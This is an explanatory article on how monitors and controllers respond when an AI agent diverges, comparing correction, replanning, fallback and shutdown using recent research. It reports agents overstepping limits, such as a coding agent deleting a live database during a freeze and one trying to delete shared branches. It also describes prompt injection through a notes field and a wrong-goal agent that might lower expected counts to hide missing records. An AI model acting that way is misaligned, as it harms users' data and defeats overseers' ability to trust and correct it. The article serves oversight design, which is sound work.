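# Choosing between correction, replanning, safe fallback and shutdown once an AI agent diverges

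## What happens after an agent is flagged, and the four responses

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting through tools, software or a machine. Unlike a chatbot, which gives a person text to use or ignore, an agent edits the file, sends the payment or moves the robot arm itself, so its mistakes take effect before anyone reads about them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents in which agents failed the people around them. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database that a founder's business ran on during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards.

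Developers try to catch such failures earlier with a monitor, an automated check that follows the agent's actions as they happen. An agent diverges when its actions don't match the goal, plan or limits that people gave it. A flag is the monitor's report that the agent has probably diverged, though it can be a false alarm. The controller chooses the response to the flag. It can be a short program, a second AI model, a person on call, or part of the agent itself.

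Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, following a 40-step plan. After step 10, a monitor flags the agent because the new database holds 1,800 fewer records than planned at that point. Some records are now in the new database, and the rest are only in the old one.

### Why detection does not settle the response

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitoring systems that flag anomalies and then either halt the agent or pass the matter to a person. These are two of the possible responses, and a flag alone isn't enough to choose between them or rule out the others. In the database move, the monitor detected that the counts differ, but that doesn't show whether running step 10 again would fill the gap or copy the same customers twice.

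Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, divide recovery into two choices: which saved state to resume from, and what to do from there. In their example, an approved version of a document is saved at checkpoint A. The agent later saves an exploratory edit at checkpoint B, the edit fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. Starting over would repeat approved work, and restoring the newest save would bring back the bad edit. The agent should resume from A, provided the approval still applies and a retry is safe. If the failed call may already have changed something outside the document, a retry could repeat that change, and there may be no justified way to continue automatically. Zhang and Liu also point out that a system could restore B, patch it later and still finish with a valid document, so a valid result doesn't show that the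 system chose the right checkpoint.

Intervening can make an agent perform worse even when its failures are predicted accurately. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. On a set of multi-step questions, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 by about 26 percentage points, and that of an agent built on GLM-4.7 by zero to four points. The critic was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax (0.90 against 0.97), but Vasudev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly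 to how well each agent copes with being interrupted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a controller, now in everyday use, in which a second model reviews the coding agent's riskier commands before they run. When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the process. The controller therefore starts with correction, then asks the user, and may end in shutdown. It escalates by counting refusals, so it doesn't need to diagnose what went wrong. Anthropic starts with correction because the reviewer sometimes blocks harmless actions (0.4% of them in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees), and ending the session each time would make long tasks very hard to finish.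 Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to new sessions in most Claude apps, according to an October update to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### The four responses

Researchers classify the possible responses differently. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) uses the three in its title. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots, uses five: continue, pause, stop, roll back and hand over. Four properties are enough to distinguish the main responses: how much of the plan is kept, whether the goal is kept, whether the agent can still act, and who carries out the response. After a flag, a controller can also wait or ask a person.

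| Response | Plan | Goal | Can the agent still act? | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Stays, apart from the faulty part | Stays | Yes | The agent, often with guidance from the controller |
| Replanning | Remaining steps go | Stays | Yes, under the new plan | The agent or a separate planner |
| Safe fallback | Set aside | Set aside in favour of keeping risk low | Only within the prepared behaviour, if at all | A prepared routine or a backup system |
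| Shutdown | Ends for this agent | Ends for this agent | No, once any wind-down is over | Something outside the agent |
| Waiting | Stays | Stays | Yes, or not until the pause ends | The controller |
| Asking a person | Stays until the answer | Stays until the answer | Usually not until the answer | The controller and the person |

Correction is a local change. If the controller tells the agent that step 10 of a 40-step plan missed some records, the agent redoes that step and leaves steps 11 to 40 unchanged. Plan repair applies correction to the plan, replacing the broken steps and keeping the others. Replanning discards all 30 remaining steps and produces new ones for the same goal. Repair and replanning differ by degree, so a repair that rewrites 25 of the 30 steps is effectively replanning.

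Safe fallback replaces the task with a simpler behaviour that someone prepared in advance. For the database move, it might be a script that stops the copying, switches all staff back to the old database and locks the new one against changes. The company may resume the move an hour later. Its controller can choose this response only if the script already exists, which supports Wang and colleagues' finding that what people can stop or undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how they deployed it, not only on the model.

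Shutdown ends the agent's ability to act, for example by revoking its access keys or killing its process. It can happen immediately or after the agent finishes the batch it is writing. Shutdown leaves the records as they were, split across two databases. It differs from abandoning the goal, the third option in Tewari's scheme. The company could shut the agent down and have an employee finish the move, or give up on the move and set the agent to other work.

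Rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, is not in the table because it determines only where the agent restarts, and a controller can combine it with any of the four responses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the most demanding way to interrupt an agent, because every step that has already affected an outside system needs a compensating action, which offsets the original step as a refund offsets a payment. Some steps, such as sending an email, have no compensating action.

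Waiting and asking a person are two ways to get more information before choosing a response. One way to wait is to let the agent continue for a few steps under watch and see whether it corrects itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,403 errors, and agents corrected themselves after 725 of them. The other way is to pause the agent until some condition resolves, such as the end of a slow check. A pause prevents new damage from the agent, but it gives no evidence on whether the agent would have recovered. Asking suspends the agent until a person replies and chooses among the responses. The reply is more useful the more closely the person looks. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and that people who face many such requests stop paying close attention.

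Both moves take time, and the information is useful only if it could change the decision. Tewari proves a version of this for plans, showing that measuring the damage before acting is useful only when some possible results would favor repairing and others replanning. By the same reasoning, there is no reason to delay a shutdown by asking if the controller would shut the agent down whatever the answer.

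### Four situations behind one flag

The missing 1,800 records have several possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The flag may be a false alarm. For example, the monitor may have counted while the last batch was still being written, and a second count a minute later would be correct. In that case, any change to the agent's course could only do harm.

The agent may have made a local mistake, such as using a filter in step 10 that skipped every customer without a postcode. The plan and the goal are right, so redoing the step without the filter solves the problem.

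The plan may no longer work because circumstances have changed. That morning, an administrator made a consent date compulsory in the new database, which now rejects any record without one. The agent followed the plan, but someone has to change it because running step 10 again will fail in the same way, as will any later step that copies similar records.

The agent may instead be pursuing the wrong goal, treating the move as a clean-up and leaving out customers it classes as inactive. It may have misread its instructions, or it may have read new ones that an attacker planted in a customer's notes field. Planting instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection.

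Reviewers can often separate these cases with a few questions. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures from the record of an agent's run, includes a checklist item on whether the agent's intent and end goal match the user's. A match suggests that the agent has strayed from a correct plan, while a mismatch suggests that it is solving the wrong problem. Real cases can still fall between the two. Anthropic lists four reasons for dangerous actions: honest mistakes, prompt injection, a model with a goal of its own (which it had not seen in practice at the time), and overeager behaviour. An overeager agent has the user's goal but oversteps the user's limits. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" of a code project also tried to delete the copies on the shared server. A controller can treat one such step as a local mistake, but several cast doubt on whether the agent understands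 its limits.

A wrong goal differs from the other three situations because correction and replanning both normally depend on the agent. The agent has to interpret the controller's guidance, and if it writes its own new plan, it writes it for the goal it already has. If the controller tells the clean-up agent that 1,800 records are missing, the agent might lower the expected count to match, or write 30 new steps that are more effective at leaving customers out. An agent that misread an ambiguous instruction may do well once someone restates it. But its assurance that it now understands is weak evidence, since an agent following an attacker's instructions could say the same. The controller needs evidence from outside the agent and a way to act without the agent's cooperation.

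Anthropic built its reviewer on this principle. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue its way past a block. The reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also saw the explanations and the tools' output. Without them, it still let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but misread something the user had said as permission. Blocking a dangerous action is the right defence whichever of the four reasons lies behind it, as Anthropic argues, but whether the agent should then get another try depends on the reason. The limits of three and 20 refusals exist because the reviewer may not have that information.

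Qin and colleagues move all such decisions into a separate layer between the agent and the machine it controls. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. Unsafe continuation means that a robot carries on after conditions have drifted outside its limits. The researchers set the sensitivity of the detectors in the simulation, so the result is better evidence that an outside layer can work than of how often it would work on a real robot.

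### Where the question was first studied

AI planning researchers took up the problem at the start of the 1970s, using a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS wrote the robot's plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a second program, PLANEX1, that carried them out. For each step, PLANEX1 kept a short list of facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every move, it checked these lists from the end of the plan backwards. If the facts for the finished task were true, it stopped. Otherwise, it carried out the first step it found whose facts were all true, which could mean skipping several steps or repeating one. If there was no such step, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

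In Fikes's example, a robot has to push three boxes together. It finds two of them already touching and skips the push that would have joined them. It then finds a door closed, gets a new route through two other doors, and returns to the original plan for the final push. Fikes called this replanning, but it would now count as plan repair because the new steps led back into the original plan.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, wrote that a program carrying out a robot's plan must be able to establish three things at every step: whether the plan so far has had the expected results, which part to run next, and whether that part can run in the current state of the world. They did not include a check on whether the robot had the right goal. A person supplied the task as a logical formula, and the program worked from that formula alone. Wilkins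 (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, extended monitoring and replanning in a later planner, assuming that information about the world would arrive as formal statements. Present-day agents have to work from screenshots and error messages instead. Tewari recounts later work on changing plans, in which Nebel and Koehler proved that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch, and Fox and colleagues argued that a stable plan is valuable in itself because people and other agents rely on it.

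Fail-safe engineering began from a different concern, that the controlling system might itself be faulty. Qin and colleagues trace their outside layer to the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly checked controller can override a higher-performing but less fully verified one. They also cite spacecraft fault recovery routines and the safety standards that require emergency stops and human override on industrial and service robots. Automated driving raises both concerns. A car that cannot finish its trip still needs a plan for reaching a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, and the system that would normally drive it there may have failed.

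## Waiting or correcting: will the agent recover by itself?

Agents often fix their own mistakes within a step or two. Correcting such an agent wastes effort and can disrupt a plan that would have worked. But if the controller waits for an agent that won't recover, the mistake can spread. The choice depends on how likely the agent is to recover unaided, and on how bad it would be to correct it unnecessarily or to wait when it needed correcting.

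### How a correction works

Three research teams have built systems that automatically correct language-model agents. Meta runs Wink (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) alongside its developers' coding agent. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Sentry on tasks such as online shopping and fixing software. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AgentTether on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a bank.

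A correction starts with a signal from the monitor. In Wink, a second model reads the record of the run every few steps and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool failures. It runs in the background, so the coding agent doesn't wait for it. Sentry examines the agent's last five steps before each action. After a run fails, AgentTether traces the failure to the decision that probably caused it and writes guidance for the next attempt. It then monitors that attempt for repeated calls and actions that depart from the guidance.

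The signal can mislead, so each system has some guard against acting on weak evidence. Ji and colleagues describe a simpler monitor that warned a shopping agent whenever its actions left the page unchanged. The warning freed the agent from a loop of useless searches. In a later task, the agent was correctly choosing product options, which also left the page unchanged. The same warning made it leave the page and buy the item without the options. Sentry therefore sends guidance only after its detector has diagnosed a specific failure. When Ji and colleagues removed that check, the agent's average reward in a simulated shop fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no help.

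AgentTether intervenes only when it has specific evidence, such as the agent repeating an identical call. It leaves a gap between interventions and picks the least disruptive one available. It also scores how far each action departs from the agent's current purpose, and flags a destructive action as possible drift at a score of 0.35 and an action that only gathers information at 0.55.

The guidance is a short text inserted into the agent's context, which the model reads before choosing its next action. If an agent keeps opening the same file, Wink might tell it to reuse the contents it has already read. Sentry adds up to five lessons from earlier recoveries that match the current failure. Ji and colleagues found that showing the agent every lesson all the time lowered its shopping reward from 0.364 to 0.296, because advice for one failure can hurt performance when that failure is absent.

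Agents also stop following guidance as a run goes on. Zhao and colleagues tracked 173 reruns in which the agent received guidance only at the start. Almost all the agents followed it at first, but 29% had broken it by the fifth tool call and half by the thirteenth. AgentTether therefore repeats the relevant part of the guidance during the run, usually by adding a note to a tool's output.

Finally, something has to check that the correction worked. Sentry reads the next ten steps and counts the failure as resolved if the agent has stopped the faulty pattern and resumed useful work. It saves the lesson only if the failure is resolved. AgentTether checks whether the agent has carried out the expected corrective actions, and then stops intervening except to break loops.

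### How often corrections help

Wink has the most impressive recovery rate. A judge model read up to 15 steps after each intervention and marked 90.93% of 5,194 runs with one intervention as recovered, and 79.07% of 5,360 runs with several. These figures are hard to interpret because some of those agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem.

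Their live trial, which switched Wink on for half of the traffic for 15 days, is better evidence. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. Both figures include the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they understate the effect on an agent that has gone wrong. In a sample of agents that did not recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the guidance (37%).

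To measure the effect of guidance on struggling agents, Ji and colleagues took 200 moments when Sentry was about to give guidance and continued each run twice from the same state, once with the guidance and once without. The agent recovered within ten steps in 60.5% of the guided runs and 33.5% of the unguided ones. In 66 pairs the agent recovered only with guidance, and in 12 it recovered only without it. The final task score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

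Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether by giving an agent built on Qwen3.7-max up to three more attempts at 123 tasks it had failed. The agent completed 85 tasks with AgentTether, 74 with guidance only at the start of each attempt, and 53 with plain retries. The benchmark identified the failed runs and let the agent start again, which a live system often can't do. Since the agent completed 53 tasks just by retrying, much of what looks like repair can be luck.

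### How often agents recover unaided

Duan and colleagues recorded 1,403 errors in ReInBench, their dataset of 1,259 runs, and agents recovered from 725 of them on their own. Two language models marked where each error began, whether the agent noticed it and whether the agent resolved it, and three researchers checked every label. A recovery counted only if the record showed that the agent had removed the problem or found a valid way around it.

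The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and documents, and 32.8% on Web tasks. The gap may not come from the tasks themselves, because a different model did the Web tasks and its records had no screenshots, which makes some recoveries harder to confirm.

Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. Agents typically noticed an error about one step after making it. On desktop tasks, 73.3% of the recoveries in which the agent visibly noticed its error came within two steps of noticing. It therefore makes more sense to wait briefly for an agent that has acknowledged its mistake than for one that hasn't. Still, 172 of the 725 recoveries happened without any acknowledgement.

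Fixing only some of the errors did not seem to be enough. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Recovery may not have caused the success, because easier tasks probably make both more likely. Even so, a controller shouldn't take one recovery as a sign that the whole run is back on track.

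An agent's earlier recovery is a better sign that it will recover again when the new error is of the same type. After recovering once, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, although some types of error may be easier to fix.

The models in ReInBench are now old. The desktop runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the Web runs used GPT-5 in August 2025. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% and its successor Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Current agents may recover more often, but their remaining errors may also be harder to recover from, so a company would need to measure the recovery rate of its own agent.

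### Predicting which agents will recover

A controller can't use an average recovery rate to decide which agents to leave alone, so Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will recover from a particular error. It receives the task's goal and up to five steps, ending with the error. A set of small classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, looks for patterns in the agent's text and screenshots. A language model reads the same steps and makes its own prediction. ReCoF combines the two and learns how much weight to give each classifier depending on whether the language model predicts recovery.

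On 238 desktop errors it had not seen before, ReCoF's macro-F1 score was 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, compared with 68.8%, 72.9% and 61.7% for the best competing method. Macro-F1 averages how well a predictor identifies the errors that agents recover from and how well it identifies those they don't, penalising both missed cases and false positives.

For a controller, the most important mistakes are the ones where ReCoF predicts a recovery that doesn't happen. ReCoF identified 75% of the errors from which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not recover, 64% for Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5. A controller that waited whenever ReCoF predicted recovery would therefore leave 25% to 41% of the stuck agents without help, unless it also limited the wait. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers gave ReCoF the location of the error, which a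 real monitor would sometimes get wrong.

Duan and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results don't show whether acting on ReCoF's predictions would improve an agent's work. An agent that won't recover alone may not respond to a correction either. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the benefit of a correction instead. They gave an agent outdated or incomplete information about a simulated household, and corrected it by making it look at its surroundings again. They ran each task with and without the extra look, and used the results to train a program to estimate the agent's chance of success both ways. The program intervened only when the expected gain justified the risk.

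Over 300 test runs, this raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling two. A simpler program that only looked for faulty information, and intervened about as often, rescued six and spoiled none. The difference between the two programs could be due to chance. Predicting the benefit is the right aim in principle, but there is still little evidence that it works better than good error detection.

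### When waiting is the better choice

Vasudev and colleagues, whose accurate critic made one agent much worse, give a formula for when corrections help overall. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without corrections, r the share of those failures that corrections turn into successes, and d the share of successes that corrections turn into failures. Corrections then change the success rate by:

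p × r − (1 − p) × d

The result is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). If corrections rescue failing runs and derail successful ones at equal rates, they help only when the agent fails more than half of its tasks. Without the critic, the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 failed only 36% of its multi-step questions, so most of its runs would have succeeded without correction and could be derailed by it.

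Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three numbers in a pilot of about 50 tasks. In their pilot on household tasks, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Corrections rescued 12% of the failures and derailed 56% of the successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of 82%, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best type of correction raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

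The same formula works for single flags if you count recoveries instead of completed tasks. In Ji and colleagues' 200 pairs, 133 agents did not recover unaided, but 66 of them (50%) did with guidance. Of the 67 that recovered unaided, 12 (18%) failed to recover when given guidance. At those rates, guidance is worthwhile whenever the chance that the agent won't recover unaided is above about 27%. This threshold is far from the earlier 82% because both the agents and the corrections differ, so a controller can't use a threshold from another system.

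This formula compares correcting with never correcting. A controller can also wait for a few steps and correct the agent then if it is still off course. An agent that doesn't recover during the wait gets the correction either way, so for that agent the wait adds only the harm done in the meantime. An agent that does recover avoids a correction it didn't need. Waiting is therefore better when:

expected harm during the wait < chance of recovery during the wait × cost of an unneeded correction

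The expected loss from an unneeded correction is the effort of making it, plus the probability of derailing the agent times the loss if that happens.

Take the agent that is moving customer records and has left 1,800 behind. Suppose that a correction takes a minute of an employee's time and that a derailed agent takes 30 minutes to sort out. With an 18% chance of derailing the agent, an unneeded correction takes 1 + 0.18 × 30 = 6.4 minutes on average. In ReInBench, agents recovered from 54.8% of desktop errors, and about half of those recoveries came within two steps, which gives a 27% chance of recovery during a two-step wait. The wait is worthwhile if its expected harm is equivalent to less than 0.27 × 6.4, or about 1.7 minutes of the employee's time.

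| The agent's next two steps | What could go wrong | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read two pages of the database's instructions | It loses half a minute | 0.5 minutes | Wait |
| Delete the old copies of the customer records | A 5% chance of losing records that take 10 hours to restore | 30 minutes | Act before the deletion |

The time losses in this example are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact chance of derailing the agent. That chance was 6% when Xiao and colleagues made an agent with correct information look again, and 56% in Vasudev and colleagues' household pilot. Across that range, the acceptable harm from waiting runs from 0.8 to 4.8 minutes, so the agent should still be left to read but stopped before it deletes. If the chance of derailing it is 18%, even a 0.3% chance of losing the records would rule out waiting.

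Guidance alone may not prevent the deletion, since agents sometimes ignore it. The controller can block only the deletion and let the agent continue reading, which removes most of the harm and still gives the agent a chance to recover. Blocking matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

False alarms make waiting more attractive, because some flagged agents have done nothing wrong and need no recovery. ReInBench leaves these cases out and contains only real errors. However, the calculation assumes that a correction works as well after the wait as before it. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, delaying the extra look by up to four actions did not steadily reduce its advantage. But in the bank tasks that Zhao and colleagues analysed, an average of 3.2 further violations followed the first wrong action. If each new step builds on the mistake, the controller should count the extra repair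 work as harm done during the wait.

The estimate also needs updating as the wait goes on, because an agent that is still stuck after several steps has missed the period in which most recoveries happen. A few recoveries take much longer, up to 78 steps, which is a reason to set a limit in advance instead of waiting to be certain that the agent won't recover.

### When to stop correcting

If a correction fails, the controller can try another, but more corrections don't always help. In the bank tasks, AgentTether's interventions during the run rescued 13 tasks that guidance at the start had failed to rescue, but spoiled three that the guidance had rescued. The 13 newly rescued tasks received an average of 11.3 interventions, and the three spoiled tasks received an average of 29.3. In the spoiled runs, repeated warnings about a required action could make the agent change its plan instead of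 taking that action.

A fixed limit on attempts is the simplest protection. AgentTether allows three retries, and on the bank tasks 73.5% of its eventual successes with Qwen3.7-max came on the first. But a fixed limit stays the same however likely the next attempt is to help. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out a better rule for a loop in which one model checks an answer or plan, another repairs it, and both make mistakes.

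Let b be the probability that the current version is already right, α (alpha) the chance that a repair fixes a wrong version, and β (beta) the chance that a repair breaks a right one. One more repair changes the probability of having a right version by:

(1 − b) × α − b × β

Another repair is worthwhile only while the expected gain from fixing a wrong version exceeds the expected loss from breaking a right one. This is true when b, the probability that the current version is right, is below α / (α + β), where α is the chance that a repair fixes a wrong version and β is the chance that it breaks a right one. In ordinary conditions, a small model solving school maths problems fixed 42% of its wrong answers and broke 2% of its right ones, so it should keep repairing until it is 95% sure of the answer. When the researchers altered the repairer's copy of the problem as a stress test, it fixed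 32% and broke 79%, which lowered the limit to 29%.

The checker's reliability doesn't change this limit, but it determines how well the controller can estimate b. Wu and colleagues' method, VRR-Stop, collects eight votes from the checker on each version and uses the checker's estimated error rates to convert them into a probability.

Counting votes alone is not enough. In one problem, the first answer of $75 was right but received only four of the eight votes. The repairer saw a version of the problem that said "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", and answered $40. The checker had the original problem but gave that wrong answer six votes. Over 500 problems in the stress test, repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one in 55% of cases, and the checker accepted 24% of those repairs by majority vote.

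Wu and colleagues also tested a more cautious method that keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. The table gives the share of correct final answers on the maths problems.

| Conditions | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | Keep the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repairs, Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
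| Altered problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Altered problems, Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

When repairs were mostly sound, five rounds worked best, and stopping early lost some of the gain. With altered problems, VRR-Stop avoided the collapse, but it did only slightly better than making no repairs, and the difference could be due to chance. VRR-Stop failed when Llama-3-8B was the checker because the model accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes barely distinguished between them. Keeping the best version worked with this checker because it rarely replaced the original.

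Unlimited repair is unsafe even with a better checker. Five rounds of repair with a much more accurate checker still cut the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%, because the repairer kept changing correct answers to wrong ones.

The stress test deliberately made repairs harmful and used small models from 2024, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current agents. The rule is simple arithmetic and applies to any agent whose rates of fixing and breaking things are known. If the controller can't estimate those rates, or its checker can barely tell good work from bad, it should make few corrections and keep the version from before the first correction. Keeping that version is possible for a draft or a plan, but harder once the agent has changed live records. Repairs to a plan also accumulate, and at some point a new plan may take less work than another fix.

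## Repairing the plan, replanning or giving up

Redoing a step doesn't help if the plan itself no longer works, such as when the new database starts rejecting records without a consent date. The agent could repair the 30 remaining steps, for example by adding one that looks up missing dates in another system, or write a new plan. The company could also give up on the move and keep the old database.

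The obvious rule is to repair light damage, replan after heavy damage and give up when neither is worth the effort. Light damage is hard to tell from heavy because the difference depends on how the steps rely on each other, how much work a new plan takes and who else is counting on the old one.

### Repair can take as much work as a new plan

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that repairing a plan is computationally no easier than writing a new one in the worst case. They studied STRIPS-style plans, in which each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and facts that it makes true or false. The plan being repaired can be empty, so a method that could always repair plans quickly could also write them quickly from scratch.

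The result holds even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. A planner could start with an empty plan and add the facts of its goal one at a time, repairing the plan after each. If every repair were quick, producing the whole plan this way would be quick too.

Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make the work harder. Nebel and Koehler found a type of problem for which a planner can write a new plan quickly, but keeping a required number of old steps is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The planner has to reach the goal and also find parts of the old plan that can be kept together.

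These are worst cases, and Nebel and Koehler expected reusing a plan to save time in many ordinary ones. One of the systems they tested spent much of its time matching the objects in a stored plan to those in a new problem. An agent in the middle of a task skips this matching because it already has the right plan. Nebel and Koehler advised keeping as many steps as possible only when dropping a planned step has a drawback of its own.

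### Why other people need the plan to stay the same

Dropping a step can create work and cause mistakes when others have prepared for it. Suppose the finance team has scheduled its invoices on the assumption that billing records will move on Tuesday, a second agent will archive the old tables after step 25, and a manager has approved the order of the steps. A new plan that moves the billing records on Thursday might work just as well for the move itself, but finance has to reschedule and the manager has to read the plan again. If nobody tells the second agent, it may archive tables that are still in use.

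In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) coined that term for the similarity between an old plan and its replacement. They measured the distance between the two by counting the actions that appear in only one of them, so swapping one action for another adds two. Repair produced more stable plans than replanning and did so more efficiently. Tewari reports that in one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. In some cases replanning kept only 15–20% of the original plan.

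The difference is expected because many plans may reach the same goal, and a planner that ignores the old plan doesn't favor similar ones. Changes to the first step are especially disruptive because people have the least time to adjust to them.

### A threshold for repairing or replanning

Tewari's model, published in November 2026, puts a price on these disruptions and works out when each choice is best. Tewari is its only author and works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI. The model has three main ingredients:

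- V is the value of finishing the task with the best plan now available, and W is the value of giving up, for example by handing the task to a person.
- d is the effective depth of the damage: the share of the remaining plan that someone must recheck because it depends on a broken step. It runs from 0 to 1.
- σ (sigma) is the stability price, which is what each action added to or removed from the plan costs the people and agents who rely on it.

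The table shows the value of each choice in the model, both in general and with Tewari's baseline numbers for a plan with 30 steps remaining.

| Choice | Value in general | Value with the baseline numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | V − effort − lost quality − σ × change to the plan | 40 − 6d^1.2 − 8d^1.5 − 7.5σd |
| Replan | V − effort − σ × change to the plan | 40 − 3 − 24σ |
| Give up | W | 30 |

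Repair takes more effort, loses more quality and changes more of the plan as depth increases. It loses quality because a patched plan usually works less well than the best new one. Replanning starts from scratch, so its effort, lost quality and change to the plan are the same at any depth.

Proposition 1 follows from this difference. Repair is better at a depth of zero, where it loses no value, but its value falls as the damage gets deeper, while the value of replanning stays the same. Replanning therefore overtakes repair at no more than one depth. A higher stability penalty raises this threshold because replanning changes more of the plan. If the penalty is high enough (about 0.67 with the baseline numbers), repair is better than replanning at every depth.

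When replanning is worth less than W, the controller should repair the plan as long as the repair is worth more than W, and otherwise give up.

Depth depends on the shape of the plan as well as on the number of broken steps. In a serial plan, where every step needs the one before it, a break at the first of 30 steps puts all 30 in doubt, and a break at the last affects only that one. If every step is equally likely to break, the average is 15.5 steps. Proposition 2 extends this to any plan:

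average number of steps to recheck = 1 + R / n

Here n is the number of remaining steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through other steps. If the 30 steps form five independent chains of six, for instance because five departments' records can be moved separately, the average falls to 3.5.

### The thresholds worked out

With a stability penalty of zero, repair and replanning are equally good at a depth d of about 0.32, where 6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 = 3. One broken step has an average depth of 15.5 / 30 = 0.52 in the serial plan and 3.5 / 30 = 0.12 in the five chains. The next table repeats the calculation for other penalties, with the values of the better choice and the next best in brackets.

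| Stability price | Best choice as depth increases | Serial plan, depth 0.52 | Five chains, depth 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repair up to 0.32, then replan | Replan (37.0, 34.3) | Repair (39.2, 37.0) |
| 0.1 | Repair up to 0.47, then replan | Replan (34.6, 33.9) | Repair (39.1, 34.6) |
| 0.25 | Repair up to 0.65, then replan | Repair (33.3, 31.0) | Repair (39.0, 31.0) |
| 0.4 | Repair up to 0.66, then give up | Repair (32.8, 30.0) | Repair (38.9, 30.0) |

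If a unit of value is an hour of staff time, a penalty of 0.1 per changed action means that each action added or removed takes six minutes of other people's time. Replanning changes 24 actions in this example, so it takes 2.4 hours of their time. Once the penalty exceeds 7/24, or about 0.29, replanning is worth less than giving up.

In the serial plan, depth varies widely around the average, so a controller that knows which step broke should use the actual depth. With a penalty of zero, it should repair the plan if the break is in the last nine of the 30 steps and replan if the break is earlier. In the five chains, one broken step never puts more than six steps in doubt, so repair is always better.

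Independent chains of steps protect a plan only from isolated failures. The consent rule, for example, could block the first step of all five departments' moves at once. Every remaining step would then be in doubt, as it would if the first step of a serial plan failed, and the agent should replan unless that would take a lot of resources. A controller should check whether several chains broke for the same reason before it treats each break as a small repair.

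Proposition 3 gives the stability price (the burden each changed action puts on other people) above which keeping a worse plan is justified. For the average break in the serial plan, the patched plan's combined effort and quality loss is 2.7 higher than a fresh plan's, but it changes 20.1 fewer actions. Repair is therefore better if the stability price is more than 2.7 / 20.1, or about 0.13.

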